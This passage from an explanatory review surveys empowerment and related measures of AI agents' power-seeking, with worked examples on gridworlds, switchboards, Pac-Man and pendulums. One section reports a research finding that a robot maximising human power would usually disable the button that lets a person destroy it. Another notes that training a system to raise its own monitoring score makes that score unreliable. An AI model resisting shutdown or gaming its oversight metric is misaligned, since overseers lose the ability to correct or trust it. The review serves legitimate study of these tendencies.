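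The same rule makes empowerment a poor measure of harm. Suppose a factory controller senses only the factory's output, and some of its settings poison a river downstream. The poisoning does not affect the controller's empowerment, so maximizing empowerment would neither encourage nor discourage it. A low empowerment score is therefore weak evidence that a system has little effect on others.

### Control that depends on knowing the state

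Sensing also matters before the agent acts. Suppose the agent has one chance to press the button that reverses the switch. Someone who wants the switch up needs to know where it is now. If the agent can see the switch, its choice carries 0.53 bits. If it last saw the switch four steps ago, the switch has five chances to flip on its own before the next reading, so the choice carries 0.08 bits. If the agent has no idea where the switch is, the switch is equally likely to end up or down whether or not the agent presses the button, so the choice carries zero bits.

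These are examples of state-dependent, contextual and context-free empowerment. An agent calculates state-dependent empowerment separately for each true state of the world and averages the results. For contextual empowerment, it does the same for each context it can recognise, such as "the switch was up four steps ago". For context-free empowerment, it first blends all the states into a single average world. Salge and colleagues give the ordering

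context-free ≤ contextual ≤ state-dependent

Blending loses information when the same action has opposite effects in different states. The ordering holds only on average, because an agent may also learn that its button is broken in its current context.

The values in bits make partial knowledge look less useful than it is. An agent that wants the switch in a particular position succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it can see the switch, 66 per cent if it saw the switch four steps ago and 50 per cent if it knows nothing. The old observation is worth only 0.08 bits, but it gives the agent a third more successes than guessing. An agent with almost any goal for the switch would therefore want to look first, which is a kind of instrumental power-seeking even though the agent gains no new possessions.

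Memory matters in the middle case, and some definitions of empowerment leave it out. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, suggest measuring empowerment in partly hidden worlds as the information between an action and a future observation, given the current observation. If the current observation doesn't include the switch, that formula gives zero even for an agent that remembers where the switch was. Adding memory to the formula would fix this. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, go further and define empowerment as control over the agent's internal representations. Their agent can't access the world directly, and it keeps whichever elements of its models would most expand its future ability to model and plan. In simulations, choosing elements this way helped the agent apply what it had learned to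 new tasks, and the benefit disappeared without the empowerment measure.

### Two experiments in partly hidden worlds

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tested an empowerment maximiser in a world that changes and that the agent cannot fully see. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It uses one unit of energy per step, can store up to 30, gains 15 when it finds food and dies at zero. In one version, each source switches between full and empty with probability 0.2 per step, and the agent can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. Between visits, the agent keeps a belief about each source, which is a probability that the source is full.

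The beliefs go out of date quickly. An agent that leaves a full source should give it a 54 per cent chance of being full five steps later, hardly better than a coin toss. With a lookahead of five, the agent went to one source and explored only the area around it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to the lookahead, since the other source is eight moves away. They left out a lookahead of ten because it required too much computation, so their explanation remains a plausible guess. For most of its life, the agent also had little reason to account for starvation, because with plenty of energy left, death lay beyond its lookahead. Its sensor reported its energy, so having the choice of whether to eat would itself have added to its empowerment.

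A separate agent, which maximised the variety of its future actions over a long discounted horizon, travelled between the two sources regularly. But its objective was also different, so the comparison can't show how much its longer horizon contributed.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with much larger worlds, including Crafter, a survival game in which the player sees only part of the map, gathers materials and faces enemies at night. Their method trains skills that can respond to what the agent observes. It estimates empowerment from how well a classifier can identify the skill by its outcome, and a second policy learns to reach states where that estimate is high. The agents gathered wood and saplings, made tools and avoided or killed enemies. They unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier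 method that used no outside reward.

This is good evidence that empowerment can lead an agent to gather resources even when it cannot see the whole world. It is weaker evidence that empowerment in general leads to resource gathering, because Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over the agent's inventory. An agent with wood can bring about more different inventories than an agent without it, so this measure already favours collecting. They had a sensible reason for using it, since measuring control over health and hunger would have rewarded skills for making the agent sick.

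The behavior of a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball depended on which variables Ji and colleagues used to measure empowerment. When they measured it over the whole state, including the robot's joints, the robot walked to the middle of the arena. When they measured it over the ball's position alone, the robot went to the ball. The robot could see everything in both cases, so the only difference was which results counted as control.

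### Retargetability

Turner and colleagues' theorems about POWER assume that the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli drop both assumptions and ask how a decision procedure responds when someone changes its settings. The procedure takes settings θ, such as a reward function, and assigns a probability to each outcome.

Take a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a way of rearranging the settings, φ, such that

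if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ)

The same rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B, so among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least as many favour B as favour A. If n different rearrangements each do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man player that can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose a careless player gets its favourite outcome 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent. If it likes death best, it dies 60 per cent of the time. Swapping the values of death and the cherry cuts that to 20 per cent, so the player is retargetable, and it is more likely to survive than die under four of the six possible orders of preference. If it gets its favourite only 40 per cent of the time and each of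 the others 30 per cent, survival is more likely under all six. Poor decision-making therefore doesn't remove the tendency to survive in this example, unless the player dies whatever its settings, in which case it isn't retargetable.

The condition is broad enough to cover procedures without motives. A player that picks an outcome at random satisfies it, and so does one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on 1. The theorem is about how many settings lead to survival, so the tendency it describes needn't involve any wish to survive.

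The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is an example of partial observation. The reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps, not on the full state of the game. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can visit other rooms and collect more items. A procedure that always reaches the screen with the highest reward will therefore leave the first room under most rearrangements of the rewards.

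Turner and Tadepalli then consider agents that have to learn. Suppose each item on the final screen earns a fixed reward, the first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. An agent that stays for the key would leave for the sword if the two rewards were swapped, provided its training had let it explore that far. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have retargeted it. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will produce agents more inclined to seek power.

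The 1,000 steps work as a horizon. If the final screen came before the player could get out of the first room, no rearrangement of the rewards could make leaving worthwhile. A short enough horizon would remove the tendency completely, just as a lookahead of four stopped the five-step investment in the take-or-build world, but a slightly longer horizon would bring it back.

The result also depends on the sensor. If the game stopped displaying the player's items, there would be fewer distinct screens outside the first room, so the theorem would guarantee a smaller majority for leaving, even though the player could still do everything it could before. Letting the player choose from a thousand wallpapers in the first room would also weaken the guarantee. This is the Dreamland problem again, and Thorstad expects many of the objections to the original theorems to carry over to their extensions.

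Turner and Tadepalli also don't yet see how to apply their main theorem to partly hidden worlds with infinitely many states, which may include the most realistic ones. They are less worried when someone can retarget an agent's individual actions but not its final outcomes. Someone who can make an agent take any action can't necessarily make it reach any goal, particularly if the environment keeps changing on its own.

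## Control over things that no goal needs

Empowerment counts every outcome an agent can bring about, even the choice of wallpaper, so a high score may consist mostly of control that nobody would use. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) work out how much of the score such control can make up, using a model in which a robot decides what kind of control to give a person.

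### Seven switches or four rooms

The person starts in a hall with four rooms leading off it and wants to reach one of them. The hall also has a board of seven on-off switches. The robot doesn't know which room the person wants, and it can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both. If the switches work, the person can flip one per step. If the doors work, the person can enter any room but must then stay there.

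Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the different paths, or sequences of states, that the person could produce in T steps. With m switches there are m + 1 choices at every step, including waiting. With N rooms, the person can enter any one of them at any of the T steps, or never enter one. So

empowerment with switches = T log2(m + 1)

empowerment with rooms = log2(NT + 1)

Over three steps, the seven switches score 9 bits and the four rooms score log2 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches, and the person would never reach any goal.

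At T = 1, the shortest horizon, the switches score 3 bits and the alternative scores 2.32. This reduces the switches' lead from 5.30 bits to 0.68, but the robot still makes the same choice.

The original definition of empowerment counts end states instead of paths, and it gives the same order.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches, counting paths | 3 bits | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Rooms, counting paths | 2.32 bits | 3.17 | 3.70 | 5.36 |
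| Switches, counting end states | 3 bits | 4.86 | 6 | 7 |
| Rooms, counting end states | 2.32 bits | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

When only end states count, the gap stops growing at seven steps, because by then the person can reach all 128 settings of the board. If the person instead acts once and then waits, the scores stay at 3 and 2.32 bits at every lag, because a flipped switch stays flipped.

A shorter horizon corrects the mistake when there are few enough switches. Over two steps, three switches score 4 bits and the rooms score 3.17, but over one step the switches score 2 bits and the rooms score 2.32. This works only if there are fewer useless options than useful ones at the first step, which is probably rare. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. POWER, the average over reward functions, is also higher for the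 seven switches if every state has a random reward, but not if only the rooms have rewards.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

The obvious remedy is to count only outcomes that somebody might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of states that would satisfy it. For each goal g they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. This is the person's capability for g:

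C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = γ_h × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, otherwise

If the process ends without reaching g, the capability is 0. The robot needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, but it doesn't need to guess which goal this person has. Capability-based power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log2 of the sum of C(s, g)^ζ over all goals g

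The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable control. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has 0 bits, because they can get each outcome with a probability of only 1/2, and log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always shows which option the person chose.

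On the switchboard, suppose the list has one goal for each of the four rooms and a fifth for staying in the hall. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal, so the list needs something like the fifth. With ζ = 2, the switches score 0 bits and the rooms score log2(1 + 4γ_h²), which is 2.08 bits at γ_h = 0.9. Lowering γ_h narrows the gap but never puts the switches ahead.

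Capability-based power does better than empowerment here only because whoever listed the goals had already decided that the switches don't matter. If each of the 128 switch settings counted as a separate goal, the switches would score 5.99 bits at γ_h = 0.9 and again score highest. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the measure. In an appendix, they consider replacing the list by counting every state, or every possible continuation of the current path, as a goal. On the switchboard, either choice would bring back the original mistake.

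The measure also accounts for human error, provided the robot's model of the person is accurate. Suppose each option on a menu satisfies a different goal, and a person picks the intended option 7.4 times as often as each of the others. With six options, they get what they want 60 per cent of the time, and with a hundred only 7 per cent. Capability-based power is highest at six options, at 1.09 bits, and is negative at a hundred. The standard calculation of empowerment gives the hundred-option menu 6.64 bits, because it assumes the person can pick options without error.

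Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version of the measure in a gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour planned several steps ahead. It doesn't show an advantage over empowerment, because every open cell counted as a goal, and opening the door also increases empowerment by letting the person reach more cells.

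### Two discount rates

The factor γ_h sets how much a delay reduces a goal's value to the person. If every goal is delayed equally, all scores fall equally and keep their order, so γ_h matters only when some goals take longer to reach than others.

In the take-or-build world, if only the ten rooms count as goals, taking leaves two rooms one step away and building leaves eight rooms five steps away. With ζ = 2, building has more capability-based power when γ_h is above 0.84. With a thousand rooms instead of eight, the threshold falls to 0.46, and enough rooms would outweigh any discount. By contrast, a lookahead of four ruled out building however many rooms there were. So a low γ_h weakens the incentive to pursue a resource that takes a long time to reach, but does not rule out pursuing a very large one.

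The robot has its own discount factor, γ_r, which sets how much it values the person's power at later times and can work quite differently from γ_h. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who wants the robot to do A or B and makes a mistake one time in ten. The robot can ask for confirmation, which takes a step, and it starts again if the answers don't match. With γ_h = 0.99, asking once raises the person's capability for the goal from 0.89 to 0.96, so the robot asks. If γ_h is below about 0.94, the delay lowers that capability more than avoiding mistakes raises it, and the robot obeys at once. Shortening the horizon by lowering γ_h therefore makes this robot less careful. The result assumes γ_r = 0, so even a robot that values only the person's current power can have a reason to wait.

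Lowering γ_r affects whether the robot lets a person switch it off. In another example, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button adds to what the person can do, but the person loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it for good if they destroy it. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would usually disable the destroy button. It would leave the pause button working unless pauses were too frequent or its help was too valuable. At γ_r = 0 it would enable both buttons, because the loss of its help lies entirely in the future and so carries no weight.

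This is instrumental power-seeking by a robot whose only objective is human power. The robot doesn't value its own survival, but it protects itself because people can do more with its help. A low γ_r removes this motive, but it also removes any reason for the robot to withhold something that would give a person more options now and harm them later.

Heitzig and Potham add that a robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. Their full objective also combines the power of many people and gives extra weight to those with the least. This matters because an assistant that maximises one person's empowerment can reduce a bystander's, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports.

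### From reaching goals to revealing them

Capability-based power and empowerment are both measured in bits, but neither is a simple bound on the other. The two actions that get swapped one time in ten give 0.53 bits of empowerment and 0.70 bits of capability-based power, with the two results as goals, ζ = 2, and no discount.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect them through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the person's goal and the path that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. If there are N equally likely goals, it can't exceed log2 N, which is 2 bits for the four rooms. They prove that

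floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions convey ≤ empowerment

where the floor is a number that depends on capability-based power.

The floor on revelation comes from a guessing argument. Suppose no path can satisfy two goals. An observer watches the path and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal it satisfied. If the person reaches the intended goal 90 per cent of the time, the guess is right at least 90 per cent of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain such an observer can still be about the goal. With four goals, the path must reveal at least 1.37 bits about the goal at a 90 per cent success rate, and at least 0.21 bits at 50 per cent. At 25 per cent, the rate expected from blind guessing, the floor is zero.

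The person's goal affects the world only through their actions, so the path can't reveal more about the goal than those actions convey. Their actions can't convey more than their empowerment, which is the most that any pattern of actions could convey.

A third version of the building shows that neither converse holds. Its doors work, but someone has swapped their labels, so each door leads to a different room from the one on its label.

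| | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working doors | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Swapped labels | 0 | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Switches only | 0 | 0 | 9 bits |

When only the switches work, a person who keeps trying the doors takes the same path whatever their goal, so empowerment can be high with no revelation. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but revelation would still be at most 2 bits and they wouldn't reach the room.

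With swapped labels, an observer who knows about the swap can tell exactly which room the person wanted, but the person never reaches it. High revelation therefore doesn't imply that anyone achieves their goal. The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed, but most people would notice after a few attempts that the labels were wrong, and could then correct for it and reach every room again. So this failure is most serious when the person gets only one attempt or can't see what went wrong.

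Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor that a company could estimate from records of how people use a system. It compares how often people get what they wanted with how often they would get it by chance. With four goals, a success rate of 90 per cent, where chance would give 25 per cent, again guarantees 1.37 bits. But the floor is also positive, at 0.42 bits, for a person who never gets what they wanted, so a monitor has to check that success is above chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor only for monitoring, because training a system to raise its own score would make the score unreliable.

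### How often the measures agree

The switchboard is an extreme case, built to make the measures differ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested ordinary cases by simulating 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and the probability that each action led to each outcome was random. The person acted once, always choosing the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted.

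The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states. States averaged 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Kendall's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When the states within each environment were ranked by each measure, the correlation averaged 0.75 between empowerment and revelation, 0.62 between revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between empowerment and the floor. A correlation of 0.58 means that two measures put roughly 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order.

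Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the floor were in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor was in the top tenth for revelation in 88 per cent of environments.

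The design favours agreement, as they acknowledge. Every outcome is one of the person's possible goals, so there is nothing useless to control, and no labels are swapped. Adding useless things to control or swapping labels could remove the agreement completely. The simulation also covers only one step, where even the switchboard's error is smallest, so it can't show whether the measures agree less over longer horizons. As the environments grew, the correlation between empowerment and revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

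### When the agent's own control is at stake

These results all concern a person's power, but the switchboard calculation doesn't depend on whose empowerment it is. If an agent could enter either a hall with working switches or a hall with working doors, an empowerment maximiser would choose the switches at every lookahead. An agent that wanted to reach a particular room would choose the doors, whichever of the four rooms it was. In the lobby example, the empowerment maximiser made the same first choice as most goal-directed agents, but here it disagrees with all of them, so empowerment gives the wrong prediction about instrumental power-seeking for every goal on the list.

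The chain of bounds also carries over, which makes low empowerment scores useful. An agent that can reliably reach many separate goals must have at least as much empowerment as the floor. An agent with 0.2 bits, for example, can't average a 50% success rate across four equally likely goals. This holds only if the score covers everything the goals concern, and only for goals the agent could reach within the score's lookahead. A low score at a lookahead of one doesn't limit what the agent could achieve in a hundred steps.

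The problem of swapped labels mostly doesn't apply to an agent that maximises its own empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that relabelling is harmless when an agent assigns the goals to itself, because it can attach each goal to whichever action achieves it. To do this, it would need an accurate model of what its actions do. The conclusions about confirmation and the two buttons apply to an assistant that serves someone else, not to an agent of this kind.

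Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, study an agent's own empowerment by asking how well the agent could do if it learned its reward only after reaching a state, and then had to choose among skills it already had. They prove that if the rewards of different states are independent and no state is favoured in advance, the agent's average gain is at least a fixed multiple of its empowerment. This is good support for empowerment as a general preparation for unknown goals in worlds with a finite number of states. In one of their gridworlds, the empowerment maximiser fetched a key that opened extra areas and then settled in the middle, as an agent that did not yet know its goal might.

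But the guarantee is only a minimum, and a state with more empowerment can still give the agent less reward on average. Suppose that from one state an agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. From another state it can aim at any of three outcomes. It reaches the intended one 80 per cent of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two at random, which gives it 0.66 bits. If the outcomes' rewards all follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, the agent gains 0.56 standard deviations on average from the first state and 0.59 from the second.

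The guarantee also fails when rewards depend on things the agent can't control. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain nothing from it. This is the switchboard's problem again, but for an agent acting on its own behalf. A similar problem arises in continuous worlds. If a robot arm can stop at any of a thousand distinguishable positions within one millimetre, it has almost 10 bits of empowerment. For any goal whose value changes smoothly with position, all thousand positions are worth nearly the same. A less precise arm or a coarser sensor would remove most of those bits without making the robot noticeably worse at achieving any such goal.

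## Balancing a pendulum

A robot arm that can stop at a thousand positions has more empowerment than it needs, and in a continuous world it could stop at any number of positions. Researchers have still used empowerment to control continuous systems, and their standard test is a pendulum. An agent that seeks only high empowerment balances the pendulum upright, and in some versions it first swings the pendulum up from the bottom.

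### A pole on a cart

In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues simulated a one-metre pole hinged to the top of a cart on a track. The agent pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, for 0.06 seconds at a time. It senses only the angle of the pole, in 101 equal bins of about 1.8 degrees. It looks ahead ten pushes, or 0.6 seconds, which allows 1,024 sequences. At each step the agent compares the two states it could enter next and picks the one with higher ten-step empowerment.

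This is enough to keep the pole upright. If the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the next ten pushes are, so empowerment is zero. When the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest if it is vertical. Empowerment can be 0.07 bits higher when the pole leans but is swinging back quickly, but the agent can't reach those states with its own pushes. The agent also can't recover a fallen pole, because in this simulation the pole ends up flat on the cart, where pushing has no effect on it.

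### Why continuous empowerment needs noise

This result depends on the bins. Salge and colleagues explain that a single action can carry unlimited information if an agent can choose any real number as its action and read the effect exactly. Each extra decimal digit adds 3.32 bits, so empowerment is infinite.

A computer simulation has a similar problem, even though it has only finitely many action sequences. Almost every sequence leads to a slightly different state, so with an exact sensor the agent on the cart would have about 10 bits (log2 1,024) almost everywhere and little reason to prefer the upright position. To avoid this, Jung, Polani and Stone add a little random noise to their simulations in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Sorting states into bins also solves the problem, but it can create false differences. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves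 0.2 units at a time along a line while the program rounds its position to a whole number. The agent seems to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

With bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, there is a simple formula. If the reading equals h times the action plus noise, then

E = ½ log2(1 + h²P/N)

where P is the largest average squared size the agent's actions may have and N is the variance of the noise. If h²P/N is 3, the agent has 1 bit, and if it is 15, the agent has 2 bits. Empowerment becomes infinite as N approaches zero or if P has no limit.

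A longer action sequence affects several variables at once. If the actions are small, their effects are roughly proportional to their size, and the problem splits into separate channels:

E = max of ½ log2(1 + ρ_1P_1) + ½ log2(1 + ρ_2P_2) + …

Here ρ_i measures how strongly the agent can affect the i-th combination of variables, relative to the noise. The agent divides its total power P among these combinations, or channels. A standard method called water-filling finds the best division, which gives more power to stronger channels and may give none to weak ones. Salge, Glackin and Polani applied this approach to a pendulum and showed how to get the channel strengths either from the equations of motion or by fitting a model to observed samples.

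### Sensitivity

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) show in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* that these strengths come from the sensitivity matrix, which lists how much each later state changes when each earlier action changes slightly. For small actions, empowerment is therefore high where the dynamics are sensitive to what the agent does. This connects empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast tiny differences between two paths grow. Tiomkin and colleagues define a version of these exponents that counts only differences the agent can cause.

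When a one-metre pendulum is near the top, gravity pulls it further in whichever direction the agent pushed it, and the effect of the push soon doubles every 0.22 seconds. Near the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back. Half a second after a brief push, the angle has changed 2.3 times as much at the top as at the bottom. After one second, the hanging pendulum is passing through its lowest point again whichever way the agent pushed it. If the sensor reports only the angle, time-lagged empowerment at the bottom is about zero at a lag of one second, while at the top the effect of the push has kept growing.

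### A long swing with a short horizon

Tiomkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that starts at rest at the bottom. Gravity can exert a torque of up to 9.8 newton metres on it, while the agent can exert only 1, enough to hold it about six degrees from the bottom. Although the horizon is half a second, the agent swings the pendulum back and forth with its full torque until it reaches the top after about 13 seconds, then keeps it there with very small corrections. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and raised a hanging pole on a cart.

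The agent can carry out a manoeuvre 26 times longer than its horizon because its empowerment rises along the way. Gravity's restoring effect weakens as the pendulum moves away from the bottom, disappears at the horizontal and reverses above it. Even a slightly larger swing therefore increases empowerment, like a step along the corridor whose cells had more and more side rooms. By contrast, Klyubin and colleagues note that a predator's short-term empowerment falls while it spends energy on the chase and rises only after it has eaten, so a short horizon would discourage hunting but not the swing-up.

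Two other versions of the measure also used a half-second horizon. One was a form of time-lagged empowerment, and the other also scored a single action, but by its effect on the whole path that followed. Both brought the pendulum upright in about 10 seconds. The three-second difference is weak evidence of a stronger pull, but the result shows that the swing-up doesn't require a score based on many future actions. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) reports that a policy can also learn the behaviour from a neural-network estimate of empowerment.

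### Changing the horizon

Each of these swing-up and balancing results uses a single horizon, but the Gaussian formula gives a rough idea of the effect of changing it. The figures below assume a frictionless one-metre pendulum at rest, a typical torque of 0.1 newton metres and a sensor that measures the angle with an error of about 0.6 degrees.

| Horizon | 0.1 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
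| Upright | 0.00 bits | 0.10 | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| Hanging | 0.00 bits | 0.08 | 0.59 | 1.31 |
| Pull towards upright | 0.00 bits | 0.02 | 0.47 | 2.55 |

For the pendulum, a shorter horizon lowers empowerment and also shrinks the differences in empowerment between states, because gravity has less time to magnify the agent's pushes. An agent that considers only empowerment might still act on the tiny differences that remain, but a small penalty for using the motor would stop it.

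The pull can't keep growing as the horizon lengthens, because the sensor can distinguish only a limited number of angles, and an agent at the bottom could use the start of a long action sequence to swing the pendulum up. If nothing disturbs the pendulum, the top and bottom positions must eventually score nearly the same, as the cells of the maze did.

Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, varied the horizon from 0 to 10 seconds in three simulated systems that settle down after a push. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate horizon, and the peak came earlier in systems that settled faster. They explain that the effects of old inputs fade in such systems, so only a recent window of control affects empowerment. However, these systems are linear, so a push has the same effect in every state, and every state has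 the same empowerment at a given horizon. The peak shows how empowerment changes with the horizon, but empowerment would give an agent in such a system no reason to prefer one state over another at any horizon.

Empowerment also depends on the kind of noise. In an earlier version of the pendulum paper, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) point out that the pendulum amplifies random disturbances in the same way as the agent's own torque. If gusts of wind acted on the pendulum just as the motor does, and the sensor were perfect, the formula would give the same empowerment at the top and at the bottom. The upright position scores higher in the table because it magnifies the agent's pushes while the sensor's error stays the same, so some of the apparent gain in control is only that the agent's effect is easier to detect.

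### Whether a power-seeker would balance

An agent gathering resources for later use would normally want them to stay where they are, but an upright pendulum falls unless the agent keeps balancing it. If the motor stops while the pendulum is leaning by one degree, then after a little over half a second even the strongest push allowed by a limit of 1 newton metre can't prevent a fall, and another swing-up would take many seconds. A hanging pendulum stays down without the motor. The calculation ignores the risk of losing the upright position this way because it assumes that the motor always works, just as an agent whose model left out cold spells saw no value in a store of food.

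There is also a good case for valuing the upright position. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can easily make an upright pole fall to the right if that turns out to be the goal, but can't raise a pole that has already fallen. Jung and colleagues compare a highly empowered state to a goalkeeper's position in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. Similarly, standing is less stable than lying down but better for someone who may have to move quickly.

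How much the upright position helps depends on the goal. On the cart, falling is irreversible, so staying upright keeps more outcomes available. The advantage is less clear for the freely swinging pendulum. From the top, it can pass through any angle within about a second and a half, while the agent needs far longer to get it from the bottom to the top. But without friction, moving it from rest at the top to rest at the bottom takes as long as the reverse, because the same motion can be run backwards.

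The agent builds up 19.6 joules of energy in the pendulum during the swing-up, which also looks like gathering a resource. But it brings the pendulum to rest at the top, even though a pendulum whirling in circles could hold much more energy, so it isn't seeking energy itself.

A latch that holds the pendulum upright, and that the agent can close or release in one step, would distinguish the two motives. An agent that wanted to keep its position safe would close the latch, but an empowerment maximiser whose model includes no motor failures would leave it open, because releasing it would use up a step of the horizon. The pendulum experiments are good evidence that empowerment finds positions from which an agent can respond quickly, but little evidence that it leads agents to secure what they have.

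### Plans that respond to what happens

The agent that balances the pendulum reacts to its sensor at every step, but the score it follows is open-loop, which means it is calculated as if the agent would choose its future pushes without sensor readings. This matters most where the dynamics are unstable. If a gust moves a resting upright pendulum by 0.1 degrees and nothing corrects it, the error grows to about 26 degrees in two seconds. The pendulum's position is therefore hard to predict from a fixed two-second plan, although an agent using its sensor could easily keep it upright.

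Abel and colleagues describe an earlier closed-loop definition by Capdepuy, which replaces mutual information with directed information, a measure of influence in one direction only, from actions to observations. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, propose a different one:

E_PR(s_0) = max over feedback policies of I(S_{T+1}; S_1, …, S_T, A_0, …, A_T | s_0)

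With a feedback policy, the agent can choose each action based on everything it has sensed since the start. The measure is the information that the actions and the intermediate readings together give about the final reading. In a deterministic world, this measure equals ordinary empowerment, because the agent could predict every reading from its actions.

The main test is a grid where a narrow bridge over water connects a cramped area to a large open one. Wind sometimes blows the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water is fatal. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water, so an agent following it stays on the cramped side. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge because the agent can correct its course after a gust. In another test, with a horizon of three, the agent mixed empowerment-seeking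 moves with a preset rule that pushed it into a U-shaped obstacle. Without random moves, the agent got around the obstacle with either measure, but when random moves occurred one time in five, it did so only with process empowerment.

Feedback therefore changes the effect of a given horizon. With blind plans, noise hides distant opportunities, and looking further ahead may not reveal them because each extra step is another chance to fall. With feedback, the far side can attract the agent as soon as it comes within the horizon. Switching to a closed-loop measure could therefore strengthen the pull towards a distant resource even if the horizon stays the same. Some closed-loop measures have no fixed horizon to shorten. Ji and colleagues measure how much an agent's skills reveal about a future state that may come from any later step, with less weight on more distant steps. A discount factor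 replaces the fixed lookahead.

Process empowerment has a flaw that also depends on the horizon. Suppose an agent watches a coin land and stay where it fell, but cannot affect the coin. Its process empowerment is zero over one step but 1 bit over two, because the first reading of the coin predicts the second. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise. They suggest a version that would count only the effect of the actions, but don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it. They tested the measure only in grid worlds chosen to show the benefits of feedback, and left continuous systems such as the pendulum to future work.

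## Rebuilding the surroundings and sharing them with others

The pendulum agent can change only its own motion, but an agent that can dig and build also changes the ground that it and anyone else living there will later have to cross.

### Digging and building

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) puts an empowerment maximiser in a small world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, handle the cell on any of its six sides, destroy the block it is carrying, or wait. It can carry only one block at a time, so handling a cell means taking the earth block there if the agent's hands are empty, or placing its block there if they are full. The agent can climb one block but not two, and it falls if there is nothing beneath it.

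The agent looks 15 actions ahead, which allows about 15 quadrillion sequences. So for each state it could enter next, it simulates 1,000 random sequences and counts the different positions where they end. It then picks the action with the highest count. Because the sensor reports only the agent's position, a change to the world raises the score only if it lets the agent reach more positions.

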